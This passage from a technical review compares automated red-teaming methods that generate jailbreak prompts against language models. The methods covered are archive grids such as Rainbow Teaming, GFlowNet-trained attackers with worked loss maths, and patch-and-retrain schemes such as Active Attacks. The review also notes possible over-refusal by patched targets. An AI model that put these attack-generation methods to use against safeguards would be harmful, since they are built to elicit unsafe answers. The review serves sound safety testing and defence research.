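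The researchers also used the attacks to patch a model. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 1,500 attacks, and fine-tuned the model to refuse the attacks from 12 of the runs. On the 300 attacks from the other three runs, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on the benchmark requests fell from 14% to 0%. The model's accuracy on school mathematics and on MMLU exam questions fell by less than one percentage point.

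A second search, run on the patched model, produced a new archive in which 39% of the attacks worked. The near-zero result on held-out attacks therefore overstates how well the patch worked. Those attacks came from the same mutator and the same 100 cells as the training set, and they had been chosen for success against the unpatched model. The second search used the same grid and still found weaknesses that 12 archives had not covered, so a cell can contain many more working attacks than the one it stores.

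### What the grid leaves out

Samvelyan and colleagues list fixed features as a limitation. If each style counts as an attack family, their grid can hold at most ten families, however long the search runs. An attack that no style describes, such as a request spread over several harmless-looking messages, has no cell of its own. The mutator might produce a new kind of attack while trying to write role play, but the program would file it under role play and keep it only if it beat the attack already there. Adding features multiplies the number of cells, so a third feature with ten values would turn 100 cells into 1,000.

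The other drawback of archive methods is that the mutator is frozen. A trained attacker learns what works on its target, but the mutator is no more skilled in the last iteration than in the first, so improvement has to come from better parents. *Stable-GFlowNet* argues that archive methods often struggle to find strongly harmful attacks because they depend on how well a frozen model follows instructions. A trained attacker can also learn to write prompts that its starting model would almost never write, whereas a frozen mutator can do so only through its instructions and the examples it receives.

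### More attacks in each cell

Ruby Teaming (2024) added a memory dimension to Rainbow Teaming's grid to discourage the search from repeating earlier attacks. This memory serves much the same purpose as the history used to compute a novelty bonus, but it requires no training.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets a cell hold every attack that is good enough. The mutator writes 20 candidates per iteration, and a judge estimates the probability that the target's answer to each is unsafe. The program adds each candidate that scores above 0.6 and passes a similarity filter. Attacks in the same cell no longer compete, so it matters less that scores can hit a ceiling, and the judge doesn't have to compare each candidate with everything in the cell. After 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, a small open model, the archive held 10,418 different prompts on average, while Rainbow Teaming's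 held 100.

That is a hundred times as many prompts, but the number of strategies is unknown. Dang and colleagues report that the two methods have similar word-level diversity. They measured this with self-BLEU, which is slow to compute on large sets, so they used a reduced version of RainbowPlus that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. The result therefore does not measure how much the other ten thousand prompts repeat one another. Those prompts may still be useful for patching, because the second search found many attacks in cells that the first had already filled.

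The reduced version also succeeded more often than Rainbow Teaming, by 95.6% to 54.4% on Ministral-8B with one set of starting prompts, and by 89.0% to 2.8% on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with another. Rainbow Teaming had exceeded 90% in its original paper, but with different targets and a different mutator, which had 70 billion parameters compared with 3 billion in Dang and colleagues' experiments. If the baseline also used the smaller mutator, its low success rates suggest that the quality of an archive is limited by how well its frozen mutator writes attacks.

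### Searching over strategies

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) stores attack strategies instead of wording. Each entry names a strategy, sometimes a second one, a persona and a way of encoding the text, and fixed templates turn these into a prompt. A mutation swaps one of these parts, so a paraphrase alone can't make an attack look new. The archive is a grid of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges, and the search filled 36 of the 216 cells.

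The best attacks scored 0.8 out of 1 against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two older commercial models, and 0.4 against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best combinations also differed between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. A grid makes such differences easy to see, which helps a developer decide what to fix.

The scores are weak evidence of harm. The judge only looks for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates from 50 answers that it gets about 12% wrong. Every attack also carried the same placeholder request for help with something harmful, without naming the harm. A target could answer that without giving away anything dangerous, so a high score mostly shows which wrappers avoid a refusal. One short request in fixed templates may also be unable to reach every length range, which would make many of the 180 empty cells impossible to fill. The templates also tie the search to the chosen list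 even more tightly than Rainbow Teaming's mutator does.

### Species without a grid

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) replaces the predefined cells with species, which are groups of similar prompts that form as the search proceeds. The program draws parents from these species, and a species that goes seven generations without improving stops supplying parents. New kinds of attack can therefore form their own groups without anyone having defined them in advance.

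The researchers compared two measures of similarity between prompts: embedding distance, and a model's estimate of whether each prompt logically implies the other. They combined each measure with two ways of grouping prompts into species. In the leader method, a prompt joins a species if it is close to the species' best member. In the chain method, it joins if it is close to any well-connected member. Every version started from the same 50 prompts and tried 2,000, with ten runs per version. Llama 3.1-8B wrote the prompts and was also the target, and OpenAI's moderation classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1.

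| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median score of the top 50 prompts | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Leader | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embedding distance | Chain | 0.80 | 55 |
| Logical implication | Leader | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Logical implication | Chain | 0.80 | 2 |
| No species | None | 0.60 | – |

The chain method scored highest with both similarity measures, but the 95% intervals for its advantage over the leader method include zero. The best versions scored well above the search without species, although the intervals don't cover that comparison. The embedding distance among the top 50 prompts fell during the search in every version, so species didn't keep the strongest attacks from becoming more alike.

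The version with two species shows how grouping can go wrong. A chain can connect prompt A to B and B to C even if A and C have nothing in common, and in this version one species typically absorbed nearly all the grouped prompts. Of the 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9, 34 descended from a single starting prompt about attacking databases. The chain method with embedding distance did much better, producing 21 species in the same score range that covered 20 topics. Without a grid, the researcher still has to decide which attacks count as alike, but does so by choosing a similarity measure and a threshold, which are harder to inspect than a list of styles.

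### Rainbow Teaming against trained attackers

*Stable-GFlowNet* reports the least favorable test of an archive. Its Rainbow Teaming baseline found 33 clusters of successful attacks, compared with 134 for the paper's own trained attacker. The paper gives two conflicting success rates for the baseline, 66% and under 4%. The lower rate, based on 38 successes, is more believable because the paper describes the method's success rate as low. The successful prompts also apparently used only about 214 different words, which fits 38 short prompts far better than the nearly 700 implied by the higher rate.

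The results of the cross-attack test look worse still:

| Target patched with attacks from | Rainbow Teaming's success rate | Stable-GFlowNet's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 0.33% | 22.5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.46% | 56.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 1.76% | 83.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.23% | 0.75% |

*Stable-GFlowNet* attributes the results in the first column to Rainbow Teaming's grid. The grid confines attacks to a predefined set of topics and styles, so they fail against a target that has learned to refuse similar ones. The limit is real, but the table doesn't support it as the cause. If it were the cause, Rainbow Teaming should do worst against the target patched with its own attacks, which cover exactly those topics and styles. It did best there, with about 18 successes in 1,024 prompts, compared with between 2 and 5 against the other targets.

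A simpler explanation is that the attacks were weak to begin with. Every patched target had also learned to refuse two public collections of harmful prompts, whichever method's attacks it trained on. The Rainbow Teaming prompts printed in the paper are mostly plain requests for a song, a poem or an outline on a harmful subject, and training on those collections would probably block many of them. A fall from 4% to 0.3% is also much less dramatic than it looks next to 66%.

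In the last column, Rainbow Teaming's attacks did make a poor patch, since Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 83% of the time. But the researchers probably padded this patch with duplicates, as they did Jailbreak-R1's, so it may have held only about 38 different prompts, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues trained on 1,200 archived attacks. Someone could test the grid explanation by labeling the attacks that got past the patch and counting how many fall outside its topics and styles. If most fall inside, the archive had too few attacks per cell, and a method like RainbowPlus would be the better fix.

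### Steering a prompted model

An archive doesn't require weight updates. Rainbow Teaming's mutator is a prompted model, and a researcher can replace it with a more capable one without changing the rest of the system. The same loop could direct a prompted auditor like Petri's. The program would choose a cell with no convincing failure, give the auditor that cell's description and a transcript from another cell, and keep the new transcript if the judge found a worse failure in it than in the one already stored.

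The archive's features would need to suit audits, such as the kind of misconduct and the setting in which the target works. The archive would then determine which situations the auditor tries, so the auditor couldn't spend the whole run on the scenarios it produces most often, though it might still write the same few scenes within each cell. Each iteration would take more computation than in Rainbow Teaming, because the target and the auditor would hold a whole conversation and the judge would read two transcripts, several times if it took repeated votes, as Samvelyan and colleagues' judge did.

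## Can an attacker be trained to sample attacks in proportion to their reward?

Archives and novelty bonuses add variety to a search for the attacks that work best. Another approach trains the attacker instead to sample each attack in proportion to its reward, so that an attack that works 80% of the time turns up nearly as often as one that works 90% of the time. The usual method is the generative flow network (GFlowNet), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021 and which researchers also use to design drugs and other molecules.

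Attackers trained to sample attacks in proportion to their reward have found many more distinct attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning. But for text, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already has the same target distribution, so any gain has to come from how training approaches that distribution or from changes that researchers made to the reward.

### What proportional means

Write R(x) for the reward of prompt x. A GFlowNet aims for

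p(x) = R(x) / Z

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, and Z is the sum of R over every prompt it could write. If only two prompts exist, A with a reward of 0.9 and B with 0.8, then Z is 1.7 and the attacker writes A 53% of the time and B 47%. Plain reward maximisation would write A every time.

Real attackers can also write countless prompts that nearly always fail, and those count towards Z too. A thousand prompts with a reward of 0.05 each would add 50 to Z, so the attacker would write A or B only about 3% of the time. Researchers therefore temper the reward by raising it to a power. At the tenth power, the thousand weak prompts become negligible, and the attacker writes A 76% of the time and B 24%. At the hundredth power, A is about 130,000 times as likely as B, so the attacker has in effect collapsed even though it samples exactly in proportion to its tempered reward.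 The researcher therefore has to choose how varied the attacks should be when setting the exponent.

### The trajectory-balance loss

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so Z is unknown. *Trajectory balance* (2022) gets round this with a loss that checks the equation one prompt at a time. Taking logarithms of p(x) = R(x)/Z and moving everything to one side gives an expression that should equal zero, and the loss is its square:

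(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

The first term is a single adjustable number, which training learns along with the attacker's weights. The middle term is the attacker's log-probability for the prompt, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The last term comes from the judge. When the expression in brackets is positive, the attacker writes x more often than the reward warrants, and the update lowers p(x). When it is negative, the update raises p(x). If the loss is zero for every prompt, then p(x) = R(x)/Z everywhere, and since probabilities add up to 1, the learned Z must equal the sum of R(x) over all prompts.

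Suppose the attacker has drifted to writing A 90% of the time and B 10%, and its estimate of log Z is correct at 0.53. For A, the bracket is 0.53 − 0.11 + 0.11 = 0.53, and the loss is 0.28. For B, the bracket is 0.53 − 2.30 + 0.22 = −1.55, and the loss is 2.40. Training makes A less likely and B more likely, with a stronger correction for B. Plain reinforcement learning would make A more likely, because A has the higher reward.

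### The same optimum as a KL penalty

The judge's score alone makes a poor reward for text, for reasons that come up below, so Lee and colleagues multiply it by the probability of the prompt under the reference model:

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · p_ref(x)

Here s(x) is the judge's score, averaged over five answers from the target, and β is 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. A number raised to the power 1/β is the same as exp(log s/β). Dividing R(x) by Z therefore gives

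p(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(log s(x)/β) / Z

which is the formula for the best attacker under a KL penalty, with log s as the reward. That is why the 76% and 24% above look so much like the 72% and 27% that the KL-penalised optimum gave the same two success rates at β = 0.1. Two attackers with the same reward and the same β, one trained as a GFlowNet and the other with a KL penalty, would write every prompt equally often if both trained perfectly.

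Trajectory balance and KL-penalised reinforcement learning share an optimum, and their losses and updates are also closely related. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) proved that trajectory balance with a reference model has the same loss, up to a constant factor of β², as Trust-PCL, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018. The learned log Z corresponds to Trust-PCL's value function, which estimates the expected reward from the starting point. *Trajectory balance* had already shown that if the attacker trains only on prompts it has just written, the average update equals that of REINFORCE on the KL-penalised objective, up to a constant. Near the optimum, the trajectory-balance updates are less noisy.

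An earlier toy experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues had seemed to show otherwise. A model had to learn a weighted mixture of 25 clusters of points on a plane. Trajectory balance recovered the mixture, while REINFORCE with a KL penalty missed some of the clusters. Deleu and colleagues found that the reward in the REINFORCE run didn't match the intended mixture. With the reward corrected, REINFORCE performed as well as trajectory balance. But their corrected version also learned from samples that its current policy hadn't produced, so the result doesn't show that training on fresh samples alone would have found every cluster. The task is also much simpler than generating text, and Deleu and colleagues expect the more advanced algorithms to have clearer benefits on harder tasks.

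### What replay could change

REINFORCE and GRPO estimate an average over the prompts that the attacker writes now. Prompts from earlier in training are no longer a fair sample, so these algorithms normally discard each prompt after one use. The trajectory-balance equation has to hold for every prompt, whatever its source, so training can also use old prompts stored in a replay buffer, which is called off-policy training.

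Suppose the attacker ought to write B 24% of the time but now writes it one time in a million. At β = 0.1, losing B lowers the attacker's score on the KL-penalised goal by only about 0.03, and the attacker will rarely write B again, so it will rarely be rewarded for it. If the buffer holds a copy of B, replaying it gives about −12.4 for the expression in brackets and a loss of about 154, which pushes the attacker strongly back towards B. This addresses the problem described earlier, in which a family of attacks drops out of the batches and never returns.

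Replay can only reuse attacks that the attacker has already written. To find new ones, Lee and colleagues also sample some prompts from the attacker more randomly than usual. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples would need a correction to do this.

### Collecting prompts, then imitating them

Lee and colleagues' attacker was a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they first fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public collections. In the GFlowNet stage, they updated it 5,000 times, using 128 prompts each time. About half of these prompts were new, and the rest came from the replay buffer. They also saved a new prompt in a separate dataset if it scored above 0.7 with the judge and was not too improbable under the reference model.

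Against GPT-2 and Dolly, which had weak defences, this stage produced an attacker that was both effective and varied. It did worse against safety-trained targets. Only 11.57% of its prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, compared with 18% from an untrained model shown five examples. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes were too rare to learn from. The shape of the reward probably makes this worse. The reward averages log s over five answers, so a single firm refusal lowers it sharply. A prompt that scores 0.99 on four answers and 0.01 on the fifth gets about a ten-thousandth of the tempered reward of one that scores 0.99 on all five.

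The second stage takes the model from before the GFlowNet training and trains it to imitate the saved prompts. This raised success against Gemma-2b-it from 11.57% to 85.16%. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the saved dataset contained 9,021 prompts. If that run had the standard length, the attacker wrote about 320,000 new prompts, of which about 3% qualified. The model trained on the saved prompts succeeded 62.71% of the time, with an embedding distance of 0.68.

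The imitation loss is the average of −log p(x) over the saved prompts, so it rises sharply if the attacker stops writing some of them. Every saved prompt has equal weight, whether it scored 0.71 or 0.99, which removes the preference for higher-scoring prompts that the tenth power had introduced. But the resulting attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward. In the paper's best method, the GFlowNet collects prompts, and a supervised model learns to write similar ones.

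The refit also made the method much less sensitive to β. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with β at 1.0 and at several values between 0.01 and 0.1. The GFlowNet alone produced either varied attacks that mostly failed or successful attacks with little variety. After the refit, the attacks were both varied and successful over most of the range.

The reference model is part of what makes β hard to tune. Lee and colleagues print three prompts that the judge scored as almost equally harmful. The shortest has a log-probability of −26 under the reference model, and one of the longer ones has −83, which makes the short prompt about 10²⁵ times as likely as the long one in the target distribution. By comparison, raising the score to the tenth power makes a prompt that scores 1.0 only about a thousand times as likely as one that scores 0.5. Long prompts as a group may still get a fair share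 of the samples, because there are far more of them, but any particular long prompt should almost never appear, however well it works.

### Whether the attacks travel

The refitted attacker's prompts also worked on models it hadn't trained against. Its prompts for Gemma-2b-it succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on ten other models. The collapsed REINFORCE attacker beat it on one of them and failed completely on the other nine. Prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues could also adapt an attacker to a new target without repeating the GFlowNet stage. They rescored the saved prompts against the new target, dropped the ones that failed, and refitted the model on the rest. The adapted attacker worked better than the old one did unchanged.

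In the cross-attack test, a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it was patched with 1,024 prompts from each method. The refitted attacker succeeded 85% of the time against the original model, between 81% and 92% against the copies patched with other methods' prompts, and 3.75% against the copy patched with its own. Its patch also cut the few-shot attacker's success rate to 1.68% and that of the GFlowNet without the refit to 0.74%. The other patches came from attackers that either rarely succeeded or kept writing the same prompt, so these results are better evidence that the refitted attacker's patch was useful than that it was especially broad.

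### How much of this is replay?

Since the optimum is the same, a clean test would train two attackers with the same reward and β, and let only one of them use replay and off-policy samples. None of the experiments here does this.

The closest test Lee and colleagues ran was an ablation that replaced the GFlowNet stage with PPO and a novelty bonus. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, that attacker found no prompts worth saving, so there was nothing to imitate, whereas the GFlowNet found 9,021. However, the two attackers differed in algorithm, reward and exploration as well as in replay. The novelty-trained attacker could have failed because its bonus outweighed the success score, as tends to happen against well-defended targets.

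Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), including Lee, varied the amount of off-policy data more directly in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. In their system, many copies of the attacker write prompts into a shared buffer while a single trainer learns from it with a trajectory-balance loss. With a GPT-2 attacker and target, going from 4 to 64 graphics processors raised the embedding distance from 0.42 to 0.49 and success from 94.5% to 97.6%. They think that more copies of the attacker explore a wider range of prompts. Yet Lee and colleagues' original program, running on a single processor, had reached a distance of 0.65 at 96.6% success, so even with 64 processors the new system's attacks were less varied than those of the method it was meant to scale up.

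With a larger pair of models (a 1-billion-parameter Llama attacking an 8-billion-parameter one), the order reversed, with the original program reaching a distance of 0.32 and the parallel one 0.35. Letting the buffer hold 150,000 prompts instead of 130,000 raised the distance to 0.37 but lowered success from 98.1% to 94.8%. The two runs also differed in how often the trainer drew on recent prompts, so the larger buffer may not explain the whole gain. In one of the system's other uses, training a model to write summaries that people prefer, too much old data clearly hurt the results. The summaries won 82% of comparisons when half of the training data came from the latest round, and 67% when the share was 40%.

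Replay probably helps, though the evidence is indirect, and part of the reason may have little to do with proportional sampling. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, which follows Lee and colleagues here, the buffer admits only prompts whose cosine similarity to others is below 0.4. The attacker therefore keeps training on prompts that a rule has already made varied, much as it would with an archive. But a buffer doesn't make every algorithm work. In the same paper, an attacker trained with a buffer and DPO, which teaches a model to prefer better outputs over worse ones, succeeded only about 0.5% of the time.

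### Getting rid of Z

*Stable-GFlowNet* attributes much of the original method's trouble to the learned Z, a single number that stands for the total reward of all prompts, though training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose the estimate of log Z is too low by 2. The expression in brackets is then too low by 2 for every prompt, and training pushes up the probability of whatever is in the batch, including bad prompts. With fresh samples, these pushes cancel out on average but add noise to each update. With replayed prompts they don't cancel, and the prompts in the buffer gain probability at the expense of all others. In a side experiment on generating molecules, trajectory balance failed to converge when the estimate started at 0, and did so only when it started at 10.

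The fix is to compare two prompts at a time. If p(x) = R(x)/Z for both, then Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, and the loss becomes

(log [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

For the attacker that writes A 90% of the time and B 10%, the first logarithm is 2.20 and the second is 0.12, so the loss is about 4.3. *Stable-GFlowNet* proves that this loss has the same optimum as trajectory balance. If f(x) = log p(x) − log R(x), the average loss over random pairs is twice the variance of f. This is zero only if f is the same for every prompt, which makes p proportional to R. The change therefore affects only how training reaches the optimum, as replay does.

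Comparing prompts in pairs also lets training ignore noise, which arises because a target's answers to the same prompt vary and so do the judge's scores. The paper's noise pruning skips any pair whose log-rewards differ by less than a threshold (0.5 in the main experiments). A and B differ by only 0.12, so training would never compare them directly. It would instead learn their relative probability by comparing both with prompts that score much lower or higher. Skipping pairs doesn't change the optimum as long as a chain of the remaining comparisons connects every prompt to every other. With a threshold of 7, far above the recommended range, the success rate held up but the number of distinct attacks fell sharply.

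### Keeping the attacker fluent

The last change does alter the optimum. A safety classifier often gives gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there is far more gibberish than meaningful text, so an attacker that samples in proportion to the judge's score alone should write mostly gibberish. Multiplying by p_ref prevents that, but it also biases the attacker toward text the reference model already tends to write.

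*Stable-GFlowNet* uses a filter instead. It takes the seven least likely tokens in a prompt, according to the reference model, and averages their log-probabilities. If the average falls below a cutoff, the reward drops to almost nothing. Otherwise the reward is the judge's score, and p_ref plays no further part. A simpler version applies a cutoff to the log-probability of the whole prompt, which penalises long prompts. The researchers trained attackers with each kind of reward and counted clusters of successful attacks among 1,024 prompts:

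| Reward | Learned Z | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's score × reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Judge's score, cutoff on the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Judge's score, cutoff on the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

With no fluency constraint, neither attacker found any successful attacks. Replacing the reference probability with either cutoff multiplied the number of successful attacks by about four or five, far more than changing the loss did in any row. Much of the improvement therefore came from changing the target distribution.

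This distribution also corresponds to reinforcement learning, but with an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Fluent prompts with the same reward should be equally likely, however rarely the reference model would write them. Yin and colleagues similarly dropped the KL penalty against a hardened target. Sampling in proportion to reward has the same weakness as entropy bonuses. It favours whichever strategy has the most working phrasings, because it balances individual prompts rather than the strategies a tester wants balanced. *Stable-GFlowNet*'s attacks show some of this imbalance, with violent crime the most common harm category, as it was for every method the paper tested.

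### How much each change to the loss contributes

With the fluency filter in place, the researchers also tried simpler ways of removing Z. They compared each prompt's f with the mean or the median of f over the batch, instead of comparing pairs.

| Loss | Clusters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Z | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch mean | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairs | 108 | 82.9% |
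| Pairs with noise pruning | 121 | 92.2% |

The methods without a learned Z found 58% to 81% more clusters than the one with it, which supports the paper's diagnosis. The pairwise loss did no better than the batch-mean loss, as the researchers acknowledge. This is because the squared difference between two values, averaged over all pairs in a batch, is twice the variance of the batch, which is what the batch-mean loss measures. The second and fourth rows are therefore the same method, unless the implementations differ in some other way. Bartoldson and colleagues had replaced the learned Z with a batch average a year earlier.

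If so, the gap between 91.4% and 82.9% success shows how much two runs of one method can differ. The gain with noise pruning, from 82.9% to 92.2%, is about the same size, and the 13 extra clusters equal the spread the paper reports between runs of its full method. Pruning may well help, but the differences in this table are too small to show that it does.

In the main experiment, the attacker and the target were both 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. PPO, the original GFlowNet and the full new method each succeeded more than 90% of the time, but their attacks formed 3, 18 and 134 clusters, respectively. Those differences are too large for the clustering threshold to matter much.

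The cross-attack test gave a similar ranking. After the researchers patched the target with the original GFlowNet's attacks, the new attacker still succeeded 22.53% of the time. After they patched it with the new attacker's prompts instead, the GFlowNet succeeded 0.03% of the time, or about one prompt across three runs of 1,024. This comparison is fairer than most in that paper because both attackers succeeded over 90% of the time before the patch. The GFlowNet's attacks formed only 18 clusters, but patching with them and the public collections of harmful prompts used in every patch still stopped about three quarters of the new attacker's prompts.

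The new attacker's lead shrank on targets it had not trained against. Its successes against gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell into 90 clusters, with a spread of 24 between runs, compared with 78 for few-shot prompting. Against Gemma3-4B-Instruct, it reached 35 clusters, compared with 31 for both Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1. The original GFlowNet never exceeded 6 on any of the four new targets, so the new method did find more varied attacks, but it was not much better than simpler methods at finding weaknesses that several models share.

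### An independent replication

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026), Ozcam, Onen and colleagues repeated Lee and colleagues' two-stage method with newer models, in English and Turkish. The attacker was Qwen3-1.7B, the target was Google's Gemma3-4B, and the judge was a safety classifier from the makers of Qwen. After supervised training alone, 8% of the attacker's prompts succeeded, compared with 79% after the GFlowNet stage and the refit.

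The attacks became somewhat more varied but stayed similar to one another. Their average cosine similarity fell from 0.62 after supervised training to 0.54 at the end, while the attacker's success rate rose tenfold. Usually, variety falls as success rises. Ozcam and colleagues still name high similarity as the method's main weakness. They argue that the harmfulness of the answers makes up for it, but it does not do so for a tester who wants coverage.

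The Turkish attackers succeeded more often than the English ones, but their prompts were more alike. When the researchers tried the same prompts on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma3, the English prompts kept most of their success rate, while the Turkish prompts lost much of theirs. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this to the lower variety of the Turkish prompts, which would fit what happened to Lee and colleagues' collapsed attacker. But two languages are too few to separate the effect of variety from other differences between them, such as how well the larger model handles Turkish.

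The replication shows that the procedure works for researchers outside the group that developed it. It is weaker evidence about proportional sampling, because Ozcam and colleagues didn't train an attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison and report no results for the GFlowNet stage without the refit.

### Small models and fallible judges

The GFlowNet-trained attackers in these experiments had between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest target they trained against had 8 billion. Lee and colleagues got more successful and more varied attacks when they replaced GPT-2 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which suggests that larger attackers would do better. But better-defended targets make successes rarer, and the GFlowNet stage already struggled with Gemma-2b-it. Each attack was a single message, and *Stable-GFlowNet* lists multi-turn attacks as untested.

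An attacker that samples everything the judge rewards will also sample prompts the judge rewards by mistake. When Lee and colleagues trained against Llama-2-7b-chat with a hate-speech classifier as the judge, the attacker learned to write prompts that the target plainly refused. The classifier still scored these exchanges from 0.72 to 0.96, apparently because the prompts themselves sounded hateful, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or below. Lee and colleagues switched to Llama Guard for safety-trained targets. Ozcam and colleagues found that swapping one safety classifier for another changed both the success rate and the variety of the attacks, and in opposite directions in the two languages. Sampling more evenly shows a tester more of what the classifier counts as harmful, but someone still has to read the prompts to find out how much of it is.

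## Does patching the target during training force new attacks?

The remedies so far change the attacker, its reward or its memory, but not the target. Active Attacks, a method Yun and colleagues published in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICML, repeatedly trains the target to refuse the attacks already found. Those attacks then stop earning a reward, so the attacker has to look for different ones.

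The method found a much broader set of attacks than a GFlowNet alone, but it also resets the attacker after every patch and pools the attacks from all rounds. Experiments that only patch the target have mostly ended with an attacker that produces a narrow range of attacks.

### What a patch does to the reward

The effect shows up in the formula for the best KL-penalised attacker, which multiplies each prompt's reference probability by exp(r/β). In the earlier example, family A worked 90% of the time and family B 80%, and the reference model wrote each of them 1% of the time. Add a family C that works as often as A but that the reference model writes only one time in a million. Suppose each patch cuts one family's success rate to 5%. At β = 0.1, the best attacker changes like this:

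| Target | Family A | Family B | Family C | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 72% | 27% | 0.007% | 1% |
| Patched against A | 0.05% | 97% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Patched against A and B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 96% |

After the second patch, C is about a hundred times as common as at the start. Most of the attacker's attempts now fail, but C accounts for about four in five of those that succeed. The attacker writes a narrow range of attacks at every stage, but its successes from the three stages together cover all three families.

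This assumes that training reaches the best attacker each time. In practice, an attacker that has spent a thousand updates on A will start the next stage by writing A almost every time, so it will rarely try B. Its replay buffer is also full of A prompts stored with their high scores from before the patch, and replaying them would keep teaching it attacks that no longer work.

### One run of Active Attacks

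Yun and colleagues deal with both problems by restarting the attacker's training after each patch. Their attacker is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained as a GFlowNet, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. It trains for 1,000 updates against the unpatched target, and they save every prompt that scores above a threshold.

To patch the target, the program has it answer each saved prompt again with an instruction to refuse, then fine-tunes it for 200 updates to give those refusals without the instruction. The program then replaces the attacker with a fresh copy of the reference model and empties the replay buffer, but keeps the saved prompts so that later patches cover them too. The new attacker trains for another 1,000 updates against the patched target, and the cycle repeats until five attackers have trained, with a patch after each of the first four.

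At the end, a new model learns to imitate the prompts pooled from all five attackers, much as in the second stage of Lee and colleagues' method. The final patch also uses the pooled prompts, so it doesn't depend only on the sequence of intermediate patches.

The comparison is fair on compute because the baseline attackers queried the judge just as often. Patching a 1.5-billion-parameter target added 1 hour 18 minutes, or about 6%, to about 22.5 hours of attacker training. A larger target would take more compute to patch.

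### What five attackers found together

Yun and colleagues ran the method three times against each of four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They cut the target's answers off at 30 tokens, so the judge received only the beginning of each answer. They then ran the cross-attack test on each target with six attackers.

Targets patched with prompts from Active Attacks resisted 99.71% of attacks on average, compared with 91.00% for targets patched with the GFlowNet's prompts. These averages understate the difference because they include each method's own attacks and the two weak attackers that almost always fail. Against only the other three reinforcement-learned attackers, the averages are 99.7% and 83%.

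The paper's 440-fold headline ratio, by contrast, exaggerates the difference, and it comes from only one of the four targets:

| Target | Active Attacks against the GFlowNet's patch | GFlowNet against the Active Attacks patch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% | about 440 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0% | undefined |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% | 0.65% | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% | 120 |
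| Average | 28.14% | 0.24% | 117 |

The first column of results stays between 24% and 31%, while the ratio ranges from 40 to infinity because the second column counts only a handful of prompts. The first column is also uncertain, since results varied between runs by 26 percentage points on Qwen and 37 on Gemma. The attacks from Active Attacks worked 89% of the time on the unpatched targets and 28% of the time after the GFlowNet's patch. Patching against one GFlowNet attacker's prompts therefore blocked about two thirds of the working attacks that the five attackers found. The remaining third is a real gain, but far smaller than 400-fold.

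Some of the near-perfect defence may be over-refusal. The patched Llama target resisted every attack from every method in all three runs, but so would a target that refused nearly everything. Yun and colleagues found no meaningful loss on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks, like the exam questions in *Stable-GFlowNet*, would not detect over-refusal. The risk is plausible because the patch also trains the target on prompts that the judge wrongly flagged. If the saved prompts include the harmless tetanus question that the judge flagged, the target learns to refuse an ordinary medical question.

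The measured variety of the prompts rose with each round and levelled off after about five. The target may have had few weaknesses left, or it may have had many that the attackers were unlikely to find. Every fresh attacker starts from the same reference model, so a family of prompts that this model almost never writes is hard to reach in every round.

The approach also improved attackers trained with REINFORCE and with a novelty bonus, so the gain doesn't depend on GFlowNets. The evidence is less clear with a different judge, where the embedding distance was 0.53, compared with 0.47 for the GFlowNet alone, a gap about as large as the spread between runs. The paper also reports the same success rate, 87.35% ± 0.15, with the old and new judges, so one of them is probably a copying error.

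### Co-training without resets

In co-training, the attacker and the target take turns learning, and neither is reset between turns. In AdvGRPO, a system built by Bullwinkel and colleagues, an attacker with 7 or 14 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 target with 7 billion took turns of ten updates each. The target earned rewards for resisting attacks and for answering ordinary requests helpfully. The attacker needed training beforehand, because the target dominated when both started from scratch. The researchers think this happened because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new strategies.

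Co-training with the larger attacker cut the success rate of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 18.8% to 4.7%. A collection of jailbreak prompts that people had written and shared still succeeded 24.0% of the time, down from 39.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weaker result. They also stopped training the target once the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the target to the attacker's few strategies.

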